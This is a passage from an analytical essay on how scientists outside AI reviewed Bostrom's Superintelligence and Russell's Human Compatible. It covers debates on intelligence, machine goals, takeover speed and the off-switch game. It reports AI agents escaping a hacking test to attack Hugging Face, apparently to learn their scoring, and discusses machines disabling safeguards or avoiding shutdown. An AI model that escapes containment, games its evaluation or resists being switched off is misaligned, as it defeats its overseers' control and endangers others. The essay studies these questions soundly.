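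The reasons Harris gives for his view have changed too. In Puerto Rico, the short timescales impressed him. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), he calls the timescale irrelevant. He borrows Stuart Russell's analogy that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in 50 years, we would start preparing at once. People often take up a subject for one reason and later find a better one, so we can't tell from his current arguments what first persuaded him.

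He has remained interested in AI risk. On the day *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he released *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a conversation with the book's authors.

*Superintelligence* could still have influenced Harris indirectly through Musk, who had recommended it five months before the conference. But judging by his own statements, Harris changed his mind because of people he knew and met. He may have given the book more credit elsewhere in his hundreds of hours of podcasts, which include a 2019 interview with Bostrom.

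### Martin Rees

Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, clearly works outside AI. In January 2015 he wrote in the Evening Standard that nobody knows where the boundary lies between what AI may do and what will remain science fiction. Khatchadourian quotes the remark when describing how people with scientific credentials had begun to make the ideas in Bostrom's book respectable. A reader could easily conclude that the book had persuaded Rees.

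Rees had already been worried about technological catastrophe for more than a decade. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century and discussed superintelligent machines among other possibilities. He wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, and in 2012 he helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Edge's 2015 prompt cited his book alongside Bostrom's as a source of the same concern.

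Rees also endorsed *Superintelligence*. In his comment for the publisher, he suggested that people inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction might think again after reading it. He had not been one of those sceptics. A dated record, of the kind missing for Harris, shows that he was already concerned before the book came out. He may have moved AI higher on his list of dangers after 2014, but no statement has turned up in which he says so or credits Bostrom.

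### Other scientists

The search found no statement by Michael Nielsen that Bostrom's book changed his view. Nielsen trained as a theoretical physicist and co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing. By 2014 he had left academic physics and was writing about open science and neural networks, so he too is a borderline case. He is a promising candidate because he explains his thinking in public at unusual length, but his essay on the subject, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, dates from September 2023, after ChatGPT and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio.

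Some of the scientists closest to Bostrom needed no persuading. Anders Sandberg, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, knew the ideas long before they became a book. In the 1990s, both men belonged to an internet discussion group whose members, known as Extropians, wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and death and hoped that people would build superintelligence to help. Bostrom first wrote about superintelligence as a possible danger in that decade, mainly for readers like them.

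The search found no first-person statements by biologists, psychologists, economists, mathematicians, or other physicists and neuroscientists that credited *Superintelligence* with changing their minds about AI. Hawking, whose name comes up most often, had already voiced his fear of AI in 2001, and Tegmark gives most of the credit to his visit to DeepMind.

Even a scientist who became worried in 2015 might have had reasons other than the book, as we can see from AI researchers. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of their main professional association, brought a group of them to Asilomar in California to discuss the field's long-term future. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, who helped organise the meeting, told Khatchadourian that they had treated it as interesting but academic. In 2015, many prominent researchers signed the Puerto Rico letter.

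Bostrom's book appeared between the two meetings, but so did deep learning, the use of large neural networks to find complex patterns in data. On a common test of labelling photographs, a Google network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent, slightly lower than the human rate of about 5 per cent. In November 2014 Google announced a system that could describe a picture in words. A month earlier Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had said such an ability would take at least twenty years. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly everyone he spoke to had seen progress they didn't expect. Scientists in other fields could learn about these results from the newspapers without reading Bostrom's book.

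Khatchadourian found that more researchers now thought the deep questions about AI worth addressing, but they did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Most were working on more immediate problems, such as unemployment, weapons and out-of-control driverless cars. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that these problems would crowd out the longer-term concern.

### The praise that made the book famous

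Musk called the book "worth reading" in his tweet, which is reproduced in the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Bill Gates also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not understand how people failed to see the size of the challenge. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who helped to found OpenAI later that year, wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Their praise brought it many readers, some of whom were no doubt scientists. But all three are businessmen, so their opinions are not evidence of what scientists thought.

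Khatchadourian reports that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received *Superintelligence* as an important work. Their praise doesn't amount to a change of mind, and as philosophers they are borderline cases of scientists. Parfit had argued thirty years earlier, in *Reasons and Persons*, that a war which killed everyone would be far worse than one which killed 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. He already believed that extinction matters, though he may have learned from Bostrom that AI could cause it.

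### How many credited changes are there?

We searched essays, interviews, podcast transcripts, magazine profiles, career histories and forum posts, mostly in English, and found no scientist outside AI who says that *Superintelligence* changed their mind about AI. Harris, a borderline case, describes a real change, but he attributes it to Musk and the conference, and we have only his recollection of his earlier view.

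This count covers only public statements that a search could find. Scientists have little reason to publish a change of mind about a subject outside their work, and a remark in a lecture or an untranscribed podcast is hard to find. Some of the scientists the book affected most may also be hard to recognise because they have since left their fields to work on AI safety.

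## How did scientists in other fields review Superintelligence?

Most scientists who reviewed *Superintelligence* took its warning seriously, but several doubted that a machine could take over as suddenly as Bostrom feared. Few of them worked entirely outside AI. The search found reviews in magazines, smaller journals and blogs but none in Nature or Science, although it could have missed a short notice. Some well-known objections come from scientists who answered Edge's 2015 question about thinking machines and didn't name Bostrom.

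### What did the reviewers think of the book?

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, wrote the fullest review by an outside scientist. It appeared in *Scientific American Mind* in 2015 and is online as *Scientific American*'s *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Koch agrees with much of Bostrom's case. He sees no principle that would prevent a machine from being more intelligent than anyone alive, and he expects competition between governments and companies to push engineers towards building one. He also agrees that the danger depends on the machine's goals, and adds that the machine need not even be very clever. For example, a program designed only to maximize investment returns might start a war and make billions from the affected shares.

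Koch thinks Bostrom takes too much for granted about what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom assumes, for instance, that it could end the risk from asteroids and natural pandemics and would spread throughout the universe. Koch writes that it "seems absurd" to treat this as given, but that the "basic theory should be taken seriously". He wants a science of intelligence first, because he doubts that anyone can design effective controls for a machine until researchers know how human intelligence evolved, how it develops in childhood and how it relates to emotion and motivation.

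Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was more enthusiastic. He reviewed the book for the Swedish magazine Axess, then translated the review for his blog, where he called the book "terribly important" (Häggström, 2014). He had so much more to discuss that he planned a series of posts.

Miles Brundage, who studied science policy at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal Futures. He concluded that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. A reader can reject this view and still think catastrophe unlikely. Brundage rejected it because he thought safety might take a very long time to work out, so research should start even if highly intelligent machines are decades away. He complained that many newspaper critics had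 missed this point and simply listed things AI couldn't yet do.

Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on policy. Bostrom wants society to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he gives little guidance on which technologies these are. He also wants AI projects to cooperate, but doesn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Brundage had ties to the field, since he was already writing about AI governance and thanked the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace for comments on his draft.

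The information scientist T. D. Wilson, who edited the journal Information Research, was the harshest critic of the book's evidence. He complained of Bostrom's "tendency to project consequences from assumptions that have little evidence at their base" (Wilson, 2017). He found the book interesting but difficult, and suggested that casual readers might do better to read a few of the reviews instead.

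Dan Gordon, who reviewed the book in "Machine Smart" for *Issues in Science and Technology*, recalls his "AI days" in the 1980s, so he was not an outsider either. He calls Bostrom's case "a serious argument" but thinks it has a gap. He says nobody knows what separates existing software from general intelligence, so nobody knows how to control whatever eventually achieves it. He jokes that Bostrom's programme of long study would give philosophers a job for life. He also suggests that developers could perhaps give a young AI something like a conscience, which Freud believed children acquire while they are still impressionable and before they can reason like adults.

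Philosophers, who may or may not count as scientists, disagreed about the book. Paul Thorn, of the University of Düsseldorf, called it "systematic and scholarly" and said that its subject was very important if Bostrom's arguments were correct. John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the arguments were badly mistaken. His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014), also covered a book by Luciano Floridi.

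The economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates of economic growth Bostrom uses in his opening chapter, responded within weeks of publication. He had already debated the argument with Yudkowsky, in writing in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their exchanges fill a book. Hanson agreed that machines will eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he could not see how a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

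Of the Edge contributors, the psychologists Steven Pinker and John Tooby gave the most developed reasons for doubt. Another psychologist, Robert Provine, wrote that people need not worry about a future clash with robots, according to his university, UMBC. Edge's question cited Bostrom, but Pinker and Tooby responded to the general fear of intelligent machines and didn't discuss his book, so it is unclear how far their objections apply to it.

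### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Tooby (2015), one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. He thinks that researchers have misunderstood intelligence. Comparing a parent with a child makes it natural to imagine intelligence as a substance that the parent has more of. If it were, engineers could make a machine steadily more intelligent by adding transistors.

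Tooby argues from the structure of the brain that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence that someone could discover. The world is complicated and a brain is small, so evolution had to produce shortcuts, each suited to one kind of problem, such as judging distances, reading faces or avoiding infection. Each works by ignoring almost everything else. For example, a habit of looking for intentions helps us understand other people but misleads us about storms. A mind becomes more capable by acquiring many shortcuts, but it also needs a way to choose which to trust at a given moment. Tooby faced such a choice when he got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

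Hanson makes a similar point about software. He thinks "intelligence" is only a name for doing many mental tasks well with many good components, so "there's no one place to improve it" (quoted in Brundage). This would be a problem for Bostrom's intelligence explosion, because a machine would have to improve thousands of parts separately and could not become better at everything by rewriting one central part.

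The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage also quotes, suspected there might be a limit because the complexity of some problems grows exponentially, so a much larger machine might solve them only a little better. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. But he presented this as a guess and said nobody knew enough to do more.

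One reply is that Tooby and Hanson are wrong about how the brain works. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an internet forum post, contrasts the belief that evolution built most of our mental machinery in advance with the belief that the brain relies on one general learning method. If the second belief is right, we acquire most of our specialised skills through that method, and a better learner would improve at many tasks together.

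Bostrom can also answer that, however the brain works, a machine made of a thousand specialised programs, each better than its human counterpart, would outperform people at practically every mental task. It would be as hard to control as a machine with a single master algorithm. Tooby himself expects engineers to build new kinds of intelligence by combining such programs, and sees no limit to how strangely these intelligences could think. His law is therefore a reason to doubt that superintelligence will appear as a by-product of faster computers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could ever build it.

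### Would an intelligent machine want power?

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks people who fear intelligent machines have confused intelligence with ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach any goal. Some men want to dominate others because natural selection favoured that desire in our ancestors. Machines have not gone through that selection, so a machine could be brilliant at solving problems without wanting to rule anyone. In Pinker's view, people who assume intelligent machines would want to dominate us are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto computers.

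Tooby agreed that people project primate rivalries onto machines. He added that the AI systems of his day had almost no motives and could act only in narrow ways, like switching a furnace on and off. He thought it would be "insane" to give them desires and the power to act on them. He expected the danger to come from people who use technology to win conflicts. Pinker's version of the objection became well known, and the introduction to his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes it again.

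Pinker's premise is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since both separate a machine's intelligence from its goals. They draw opposite conclusions because Bostrom adds instrumental convergence, by which machines with unrelated final goals may still compete with us for the same resources. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) uses this idea to answer Pinker, and compares such machines to invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them. MIRI is not neutral, since Yudkowsky and Soares both work there, but its reply addresses an argument that Bostrom makes in the book.

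In his Edge essay, Pinker considers a machine so good at one goal, such as obtaining energy, that it undermines others, such as human safety. He answers that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. He expects AI to arrive slowly, with people correcting the machine "at every stage", as they did with table saws and food processors. Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a later exchange, complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence, which is only partly fair given this earlier argument.

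Pinker then asks whether a machine would deliberately disable its safeguards, and here he does rely on the point about alpha males. This doesn't cover Bostrom's case, in which the machine disables a safeguard because the safeguard gets in the way of an ordinary task. The objection from evolution therefore works against anyone who thinks intelligent machines will naturally crave power, but to answer Bostrom, Pinker needs his other claim, that progress will be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes.

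Developers have since built the sort of machine that Tooby advised against, because customers want systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of the 1,200 or so agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. This fits Bostrom's account better than Pinker's, since that motive doesn't resemble a primate's wish to dominate. But it was a single incident, and we would expect break-ins to be more likely in a hacking test than in other work.

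### Do machines need real goals to be dangerous?

Searle's objection comes from his best-known argument, the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he sees only as shapes. He looks up the shapes, copies out the prescribed answer, and passes it back. The people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle thinks a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only handles symbols according to rules.

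Searle had applied this to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, in an earlier piece for The New York Review of Books about a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that Kasparov was thinking about chess, whereas Deep Blue shuffled symbols that meant nothing to it. He also compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which nobody thinks could digest a pizza, however perfect the simulation.

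His argument against Bostrom, which several of his critics quote at length, goes roughly like this:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols.
2. Manipulating symbols is not enough to produce consciousness.
3. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A machine could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
5. So superintelligent computers that rise up by themselves are "not a real danger".

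Searle accepts that a person could program robots to kill. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) introduces his essay as an attempt to "reassure us".

Philosophers have argued about steps 2 and 3 for decades, but Bostrom's defenders mostly attack step 4. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) says that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI comes from its behaviour. A self-driving car needs no motive to run someone over, so Google works hard to make its cars safe.

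In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Searle is right about the Chinese room. He notes that Searle has admitted a computer could in principle copy all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Even if the copy has no real desires, it must contain something that plays the same role in its behaviour, or it would not behave as the person does. Häggström calls these things "z-desires" (z for zombie). A person can come to want humanity dead, so the copy can come to z-want it, and it will then act in the same way.

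He gives a more ordinary example from chess. A chess program can play many quick games against itself and adjust the value it places on various positions. It may come to favour positions with both its rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. An opponent will still lose even after learning that the program only z-wants its rooks there.

Software can also do serious damage without malice. MIRI recalls that in 2012 faulty trading software lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. In a reply that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell made the point mathematically, without referring to what the system feels. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. In Russell's story about the acidic oceans, one of those other variables is the oxygen in the atmosphere. If people care about one of the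 neglected variables, they may hate the result.

Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. He says his definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness, and adds in a note that it seems irrelevant to his concerns whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something). MIRI points out that Searle mentions neither passage.

I think the replies succeed against step 4. A stronger version of the objection would be that nothing can plan as well as a person without being conscious, so unconscious machines will never become capable enough to threaten us. MIRI admits that we can't rule this out, because we don't know what consciousness is for. But Searle could not easily use this version, because when he reviewed Kurzweil he assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. Consciousness does matter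 in another way, since people would have to consider the welfare of a machine that could feel.

### Could one project suddenly overtake the world?

Hanson mainly objects to the inference that a clever machine could become a machine that rules. Suppose one project does 1 per cent of the world's software development. If it invents tools that double its speed and sells them, its competitors speed up too, and its share stays the same. If it keeps the tools secret, it gives up the income from selling them and still produces only 2 units of work for every 99 produced by others. To match everyone else combined, it would have to become 99 times as productive while they made no progress.

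Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. People in the year 1000 who had heard that something powerful called "industry" was coming, and that it would involve iron, might have imagined a blacksmith forging an "industry" and using it to threaten the town. Industry actually consisted of thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects machine intelligence to spread in the same way.

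In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he supported this with evidence about research in general. If progress usually came in a few great leaps, a few papers would receive a very large share of the citations in their field, and he says this happens in no field. Most innovation consists of many small improvements.

Grace doubted another part of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expects growth to accelerate after a "crossover", the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. The crossover matters only if more effort produces faster progress. According to Brundage, Grace looked at past technologies and found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between increased funding and progress.

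Bostrom's defenders can answer that a machine able to do research could run as thousands of copies, so a 99-fold increase may not be far-fetched. Hanson would say that other people's software has the same advantage, and that other people own most of the computers. He allows one exception, which is that a human brain copied into a computer might be useless until the last details were right and then suddenly very useful. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate rise is more likely than a slow one. Brundage thinks the book "hardly settles the issue", and I think that's right, since both sides are using analogies to reason about a situation that has never occurred.

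The disagreement affects how much warning people would get and who would end up in control. But gradual progress isn't necessarily safe. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson still expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and the planet's future rulers to be very unlike us. Brundage says Bostrom's work on giving machines acceptable goals would be useful even if no machine ever became dominant.

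Some reviewers also thought Bostrom was predicting that superintelligence would come soon. Searle summarised the book as a warning that we will "soon" have computers as intelligent as we are. MIRI points out that Bostrom was less confident of this than the AI researchers surveyed in 2013. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2070, and Bostrom thought they gave too little probability to later dates.

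### Which of the reviewers' premises have failed?

Pinker wrote in 2015 that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which is no longer true. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. But by May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as METR's tests can reliably measure. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figures don't show how fast AI is improving at everything else.

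Pinker also doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to build a machine with the full range of human abilities, but several of the world's richest companies are now trying to. His more important claim was that slow progress would leave time to correct mistakes. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this. The safeguards failed, since the agents got out of a test that was supposed to isolate them, but people discovered the attack within days and could learn from it, which is the kind of feedback Pinker expected.

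Gordon based his doubts on Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz Jeopardy. At a demonstration in 2014, he saw that it still needed endless retraining for each new subject, and he found no sign that it would lead to general intelligence. Later systems have learned many subjects from a single course of training. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. Gordon had allowed that intelligence "might 'emerge'" from greater scale alone, and later results fit that suggestion better than his doubts.

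The same results are a problem for Tooby, who denied that general intelligence would simply appear once computers were big enough. He could answer that a large network forms many specialised programs as it learns, which is consistent with his law. But he thought engineers would have to design those programs one by one, and they did not. Engineers also went ahead without the science of intelligence that Koch wanted them to have first. If Koch was right that effective control depends on that science, the situation is worse now than when he wrote.

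Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom didn't seem different from earlier ones. The first claim could still be true, but the second is now hard to defend. His argument against a sudden takeover by one project doesn't depend on either claim. Several companies have advanced quickly and stayed fairly close together, which is roughly what he would expect if good ideas spread.

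No measurement affects Searle's objection either, because he never based it on what computers could not do. In his sense of the word, a system could solve every problem in FrontierMath without understanding any mathematics, and his critics would again reply that this lack of understanding makes it no safer. Wilson's complaint is partly out of date, because researchers can now test some of Bostrom's assumptions about how machines pursue goals on real systems. They still have no evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody has built one.

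## How did scientists outside AI receive Human Compatible?

Most scientists outside AI who wrote about *Human Compatible* praised it, but hardly any said it had changed their view. The clearest convert was Judea Pearl, himself an AI researcher. The closest to a convert outside the field is Robin Lovelace, a transport researcher who says Russell's book taught him a great deal about the subject. The main critics attacked Russell's idea of intelligence, doubting that a machine could be clever enough to threaten humanity and still lack ordinary common sense.

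### Praise and changes of mind

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, called the book "the most important book I have read in quite some time" in advance praise that CHAI published on 8 October 2019. He said that Russell explains clearly how superintelligence threatens human control, and that his solution is new and gives "a reason for hope". Kahneman evidently accepted that the danger was real, but he didn't say what he had thought before reading the book, so Russell may have persuaded him or put into words a worry he already had. His first sentence still appeared in the publicity for the British reissue four years later, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023).

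Judea Pearl wrote in his endorsement that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. But Pearl is himself an AI researcher. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and developed Bayesian networks, which let computers reason with probabilities. We found no dated record of his earlier view. He said he listened to Russell because Russell is "a leading authority on AI", unlike the "outside alarmists and futurists", so Russell's reputation may have persuaded him as much as the arguments did.

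Other readers also valued Russell's reputation. Martin Rees welcomed a balanced appraisal from "a respected leading authority". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that the book was important partly as "proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Neither man needed persuading, because Rees had worried about technological catastrophe since at least 2003 and the book quotes Alexander arguing for starting research early. Tegmark and Harris, who also endorsed the book, had been speaking about the danger for years. Still, a scientist who had dismissed Bostrom because he was a philosopher might have listened to Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

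The best evidence from a scientist outside AI is *Human compatible book review*, a blog post of 22 February 2021 by a professor of transport data science (Lovelace, 2021). Lovelace wrote that *Human Compatible* was the first book he had read on the subject and that it had "greatly enhanced my understanding". He uses and develops computer tools, including software that helps planners decide where to build cycle routes, but his main work is on transport.

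Lovelace found it "astonishing" that a Stanford report had called superhuman robots probably impossible when AI researchers were making such rapid progress. He thought people should at least consider the possibility that superintelligence could destroy humanity. He also liked Russell's proposal to build humility into machines by having them check what people want, since even very intelligent people change their minds. But he objected that a rogue researcher could ignore Russell's plan, and that a superintelligent machine might persuade people to give up control of it.

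He posted this 21 months before ChatGPT was released, so neither the chatbot nor the warnings that followed it can have influenced him. However, he describes learning about a subject and doesn't say that he had previously dismissed the danger. He had also heard Russell on a Guardian podcast in October 2019, which may have given him some of the ideas before he read the book.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good with evidence, gives a similar account in *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*. The reader "put down this book agreeing that we need to control AI" and recommended it to social scientists, but doesn't say what they believed beforehand. The post doesn't show their field either, so we can't count them as an outside scientist.

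The physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Russell about the book on his podcast. His introduction, in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, is sympathetic but doesn't mention the book changing his mind. He suggests that human-like AI is still some way off, but that people may soon have to think seriously about the motives of artificial agents. The search for scientists who credited the book with changing their minds covered little more than its publicity, a few reviews and some blog posts, so it may well have missed some.

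### Why would a machine let people switch it off?

Kahneman's "novel solution" is Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people want. Russell gives their designers three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

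Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), three years before the book appeared. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, or switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

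Suppose a household robot is considering throwing away a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner would be glad, which we count as +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner still needs them, which we count as −10. If the robot is off, nothing happens, which counts as 0.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the papers away at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
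| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and lets the owner stop it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the owner prevents a loss of 10 in 40 per cent of cases. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the owner, and the owner's decision shows what that is. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot should conclude that throwing the papers away was a bad idea.

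A robot whose fixed objective is to clear the desk has no such reason to wait, because its owner can only get in the way. Earlier, Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a machine with no preference between disabling the switch and turning itself off. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences can instead have an incentive to keep the switch working.

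In general, let *U* be the value of the action to the person, and let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to ask is then

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of the better alternative. For the papers, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, however confident the robot is.

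This result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's goal really is to do what is best for the person, by the person's own standards.
- The robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.
- The person knows which it is and decides accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing. A self-driving car that has to brake within half a second can't wait for an answer.

People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether or not the papers are rubbish, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*. When the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still much better than acting at once. At 40 per cent, asking is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the owner.

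When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should let the person decide only if the person is less likely to be wrong. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. This is awkward for Russell, because he wants machines to keep learning what people want, and a machine that has learned a lot will be more confident.

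Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a very young child. The car should not offer the child a way to turn it off. Few people would object to that, but a superintelligent machine might see adults the way we see toddlers.

The authors also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who is wrong in 45 per cent of decisions worth 1 unit could be wrong in only 12 per cent of decisions worth 10. If people are like this, a machine would have most reason to defer to them when the stakes are highest. Russell makes a related point in the book, where he says that to avoid disaster we need only assume that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail.

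*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the machine and the person know different things. It finds that even if the person is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes requires the machine to avoid being switched off. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. Russell co-authored the paper, so he has helped to show the limits of his own argument. But his second principle, that machines should be uncertain about human preferences, still matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people reason imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it has this uncertainty.

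A psychologist or an economist might object that people's choices are poor evidence of what they want. Kahneman showed that people make systematic errors when they choose. Russell concedes that people "cannot possibly behave rationally", since we can't even find the best moves in chess. He assumes only that an adult who watched detailed films of two possible future lives could say which they preferred, or that they had no preference.

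Some preferences are still inconsistent. Russell imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot brings, this person will ask for a different one. But if they prefer any pizza to none, the robot can at least satisfy that preference.

The mathematical off-switch argument starts with a machine whose objective is already what is best for people. It doesn't show how to build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current training methods could reliably produce one.

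### Is a machine that suffocates everyone intelligent?

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for Nature on 2 October 2019. As an ethicist, he is a borderline example of a scientist outside AI. He found Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent. Leslie "struggles to identify any intelligence" in Russell's imaginary machine that reverses ocean acidification by using up the oxygen people breathe. He also thought Russell had failed to show that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

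CHAI's page of advance praise nevertheless quotes Nature as calling the book "a major stride in AI studies". The line probably comes from Leslie's review, which appeared six days earlier. If so, anyone who read only the publicity would not have known that Leslie doubted Russell's main warning.

Russell's best answer to the complaint about intelligence is that his definition describes only how well an agent's actions serve its objectives. For example, a cyclist with no brakes who has to hit one of two walls will choose the one she would hit at ten miles an hour over the one she would hit at twenty. Her choice is rational even if she calculates nothing. In the same sense, the machine that cures the oceans is intelligent because it finds an effective way to do what people told it to.

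The definition doesn't specify which objectives the agent has. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* compares this to a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. Leslie could reply that better driving is a skill and that intelligence requires more. He and Russell would then disagree mainly about the word "intelligence", and settling that would not change the outcome in Russell's story, in which people suffocate.

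Leslie has a point, though. Readers could easily be confused when Russell measures intelligence by how well a machine achieves its objectives but also says the field went wrong by adopting this as its aim. The two positions are compatible, since we can judge a car's engine by its power and still refuse to drive the car without brakes.

Russell also addresses whether superintelligence will ever arrive. In reply to the Stanford report that Lovelace found astonishing, he asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. He also rejects the argument that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet their survival depends on us. These replies counter the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but showing that it is possible doesn't settle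 Leslie's weaker claim that Russell hadn't convinced him it would happen.

### Would a superintelligent machine have common sense?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer science professor at Portland State University, made a similar objection in the New York Times. She is an AI researcher, so her view doesn't tell us how outsiders reacted, but her argument rests on how human minds work. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, thinks nothing with general intelligence would do that. She argues roughly as follows:

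1. In people, emotions, desires, social judgement and a sense of self are all parts of general intelligence, and we can't easily separate them from the rest.
2. The same is probably true of any machine with general intelligence.
3. Such a machine would develop its goals gradually, through living in human society, so nobody could simply insert a goal.
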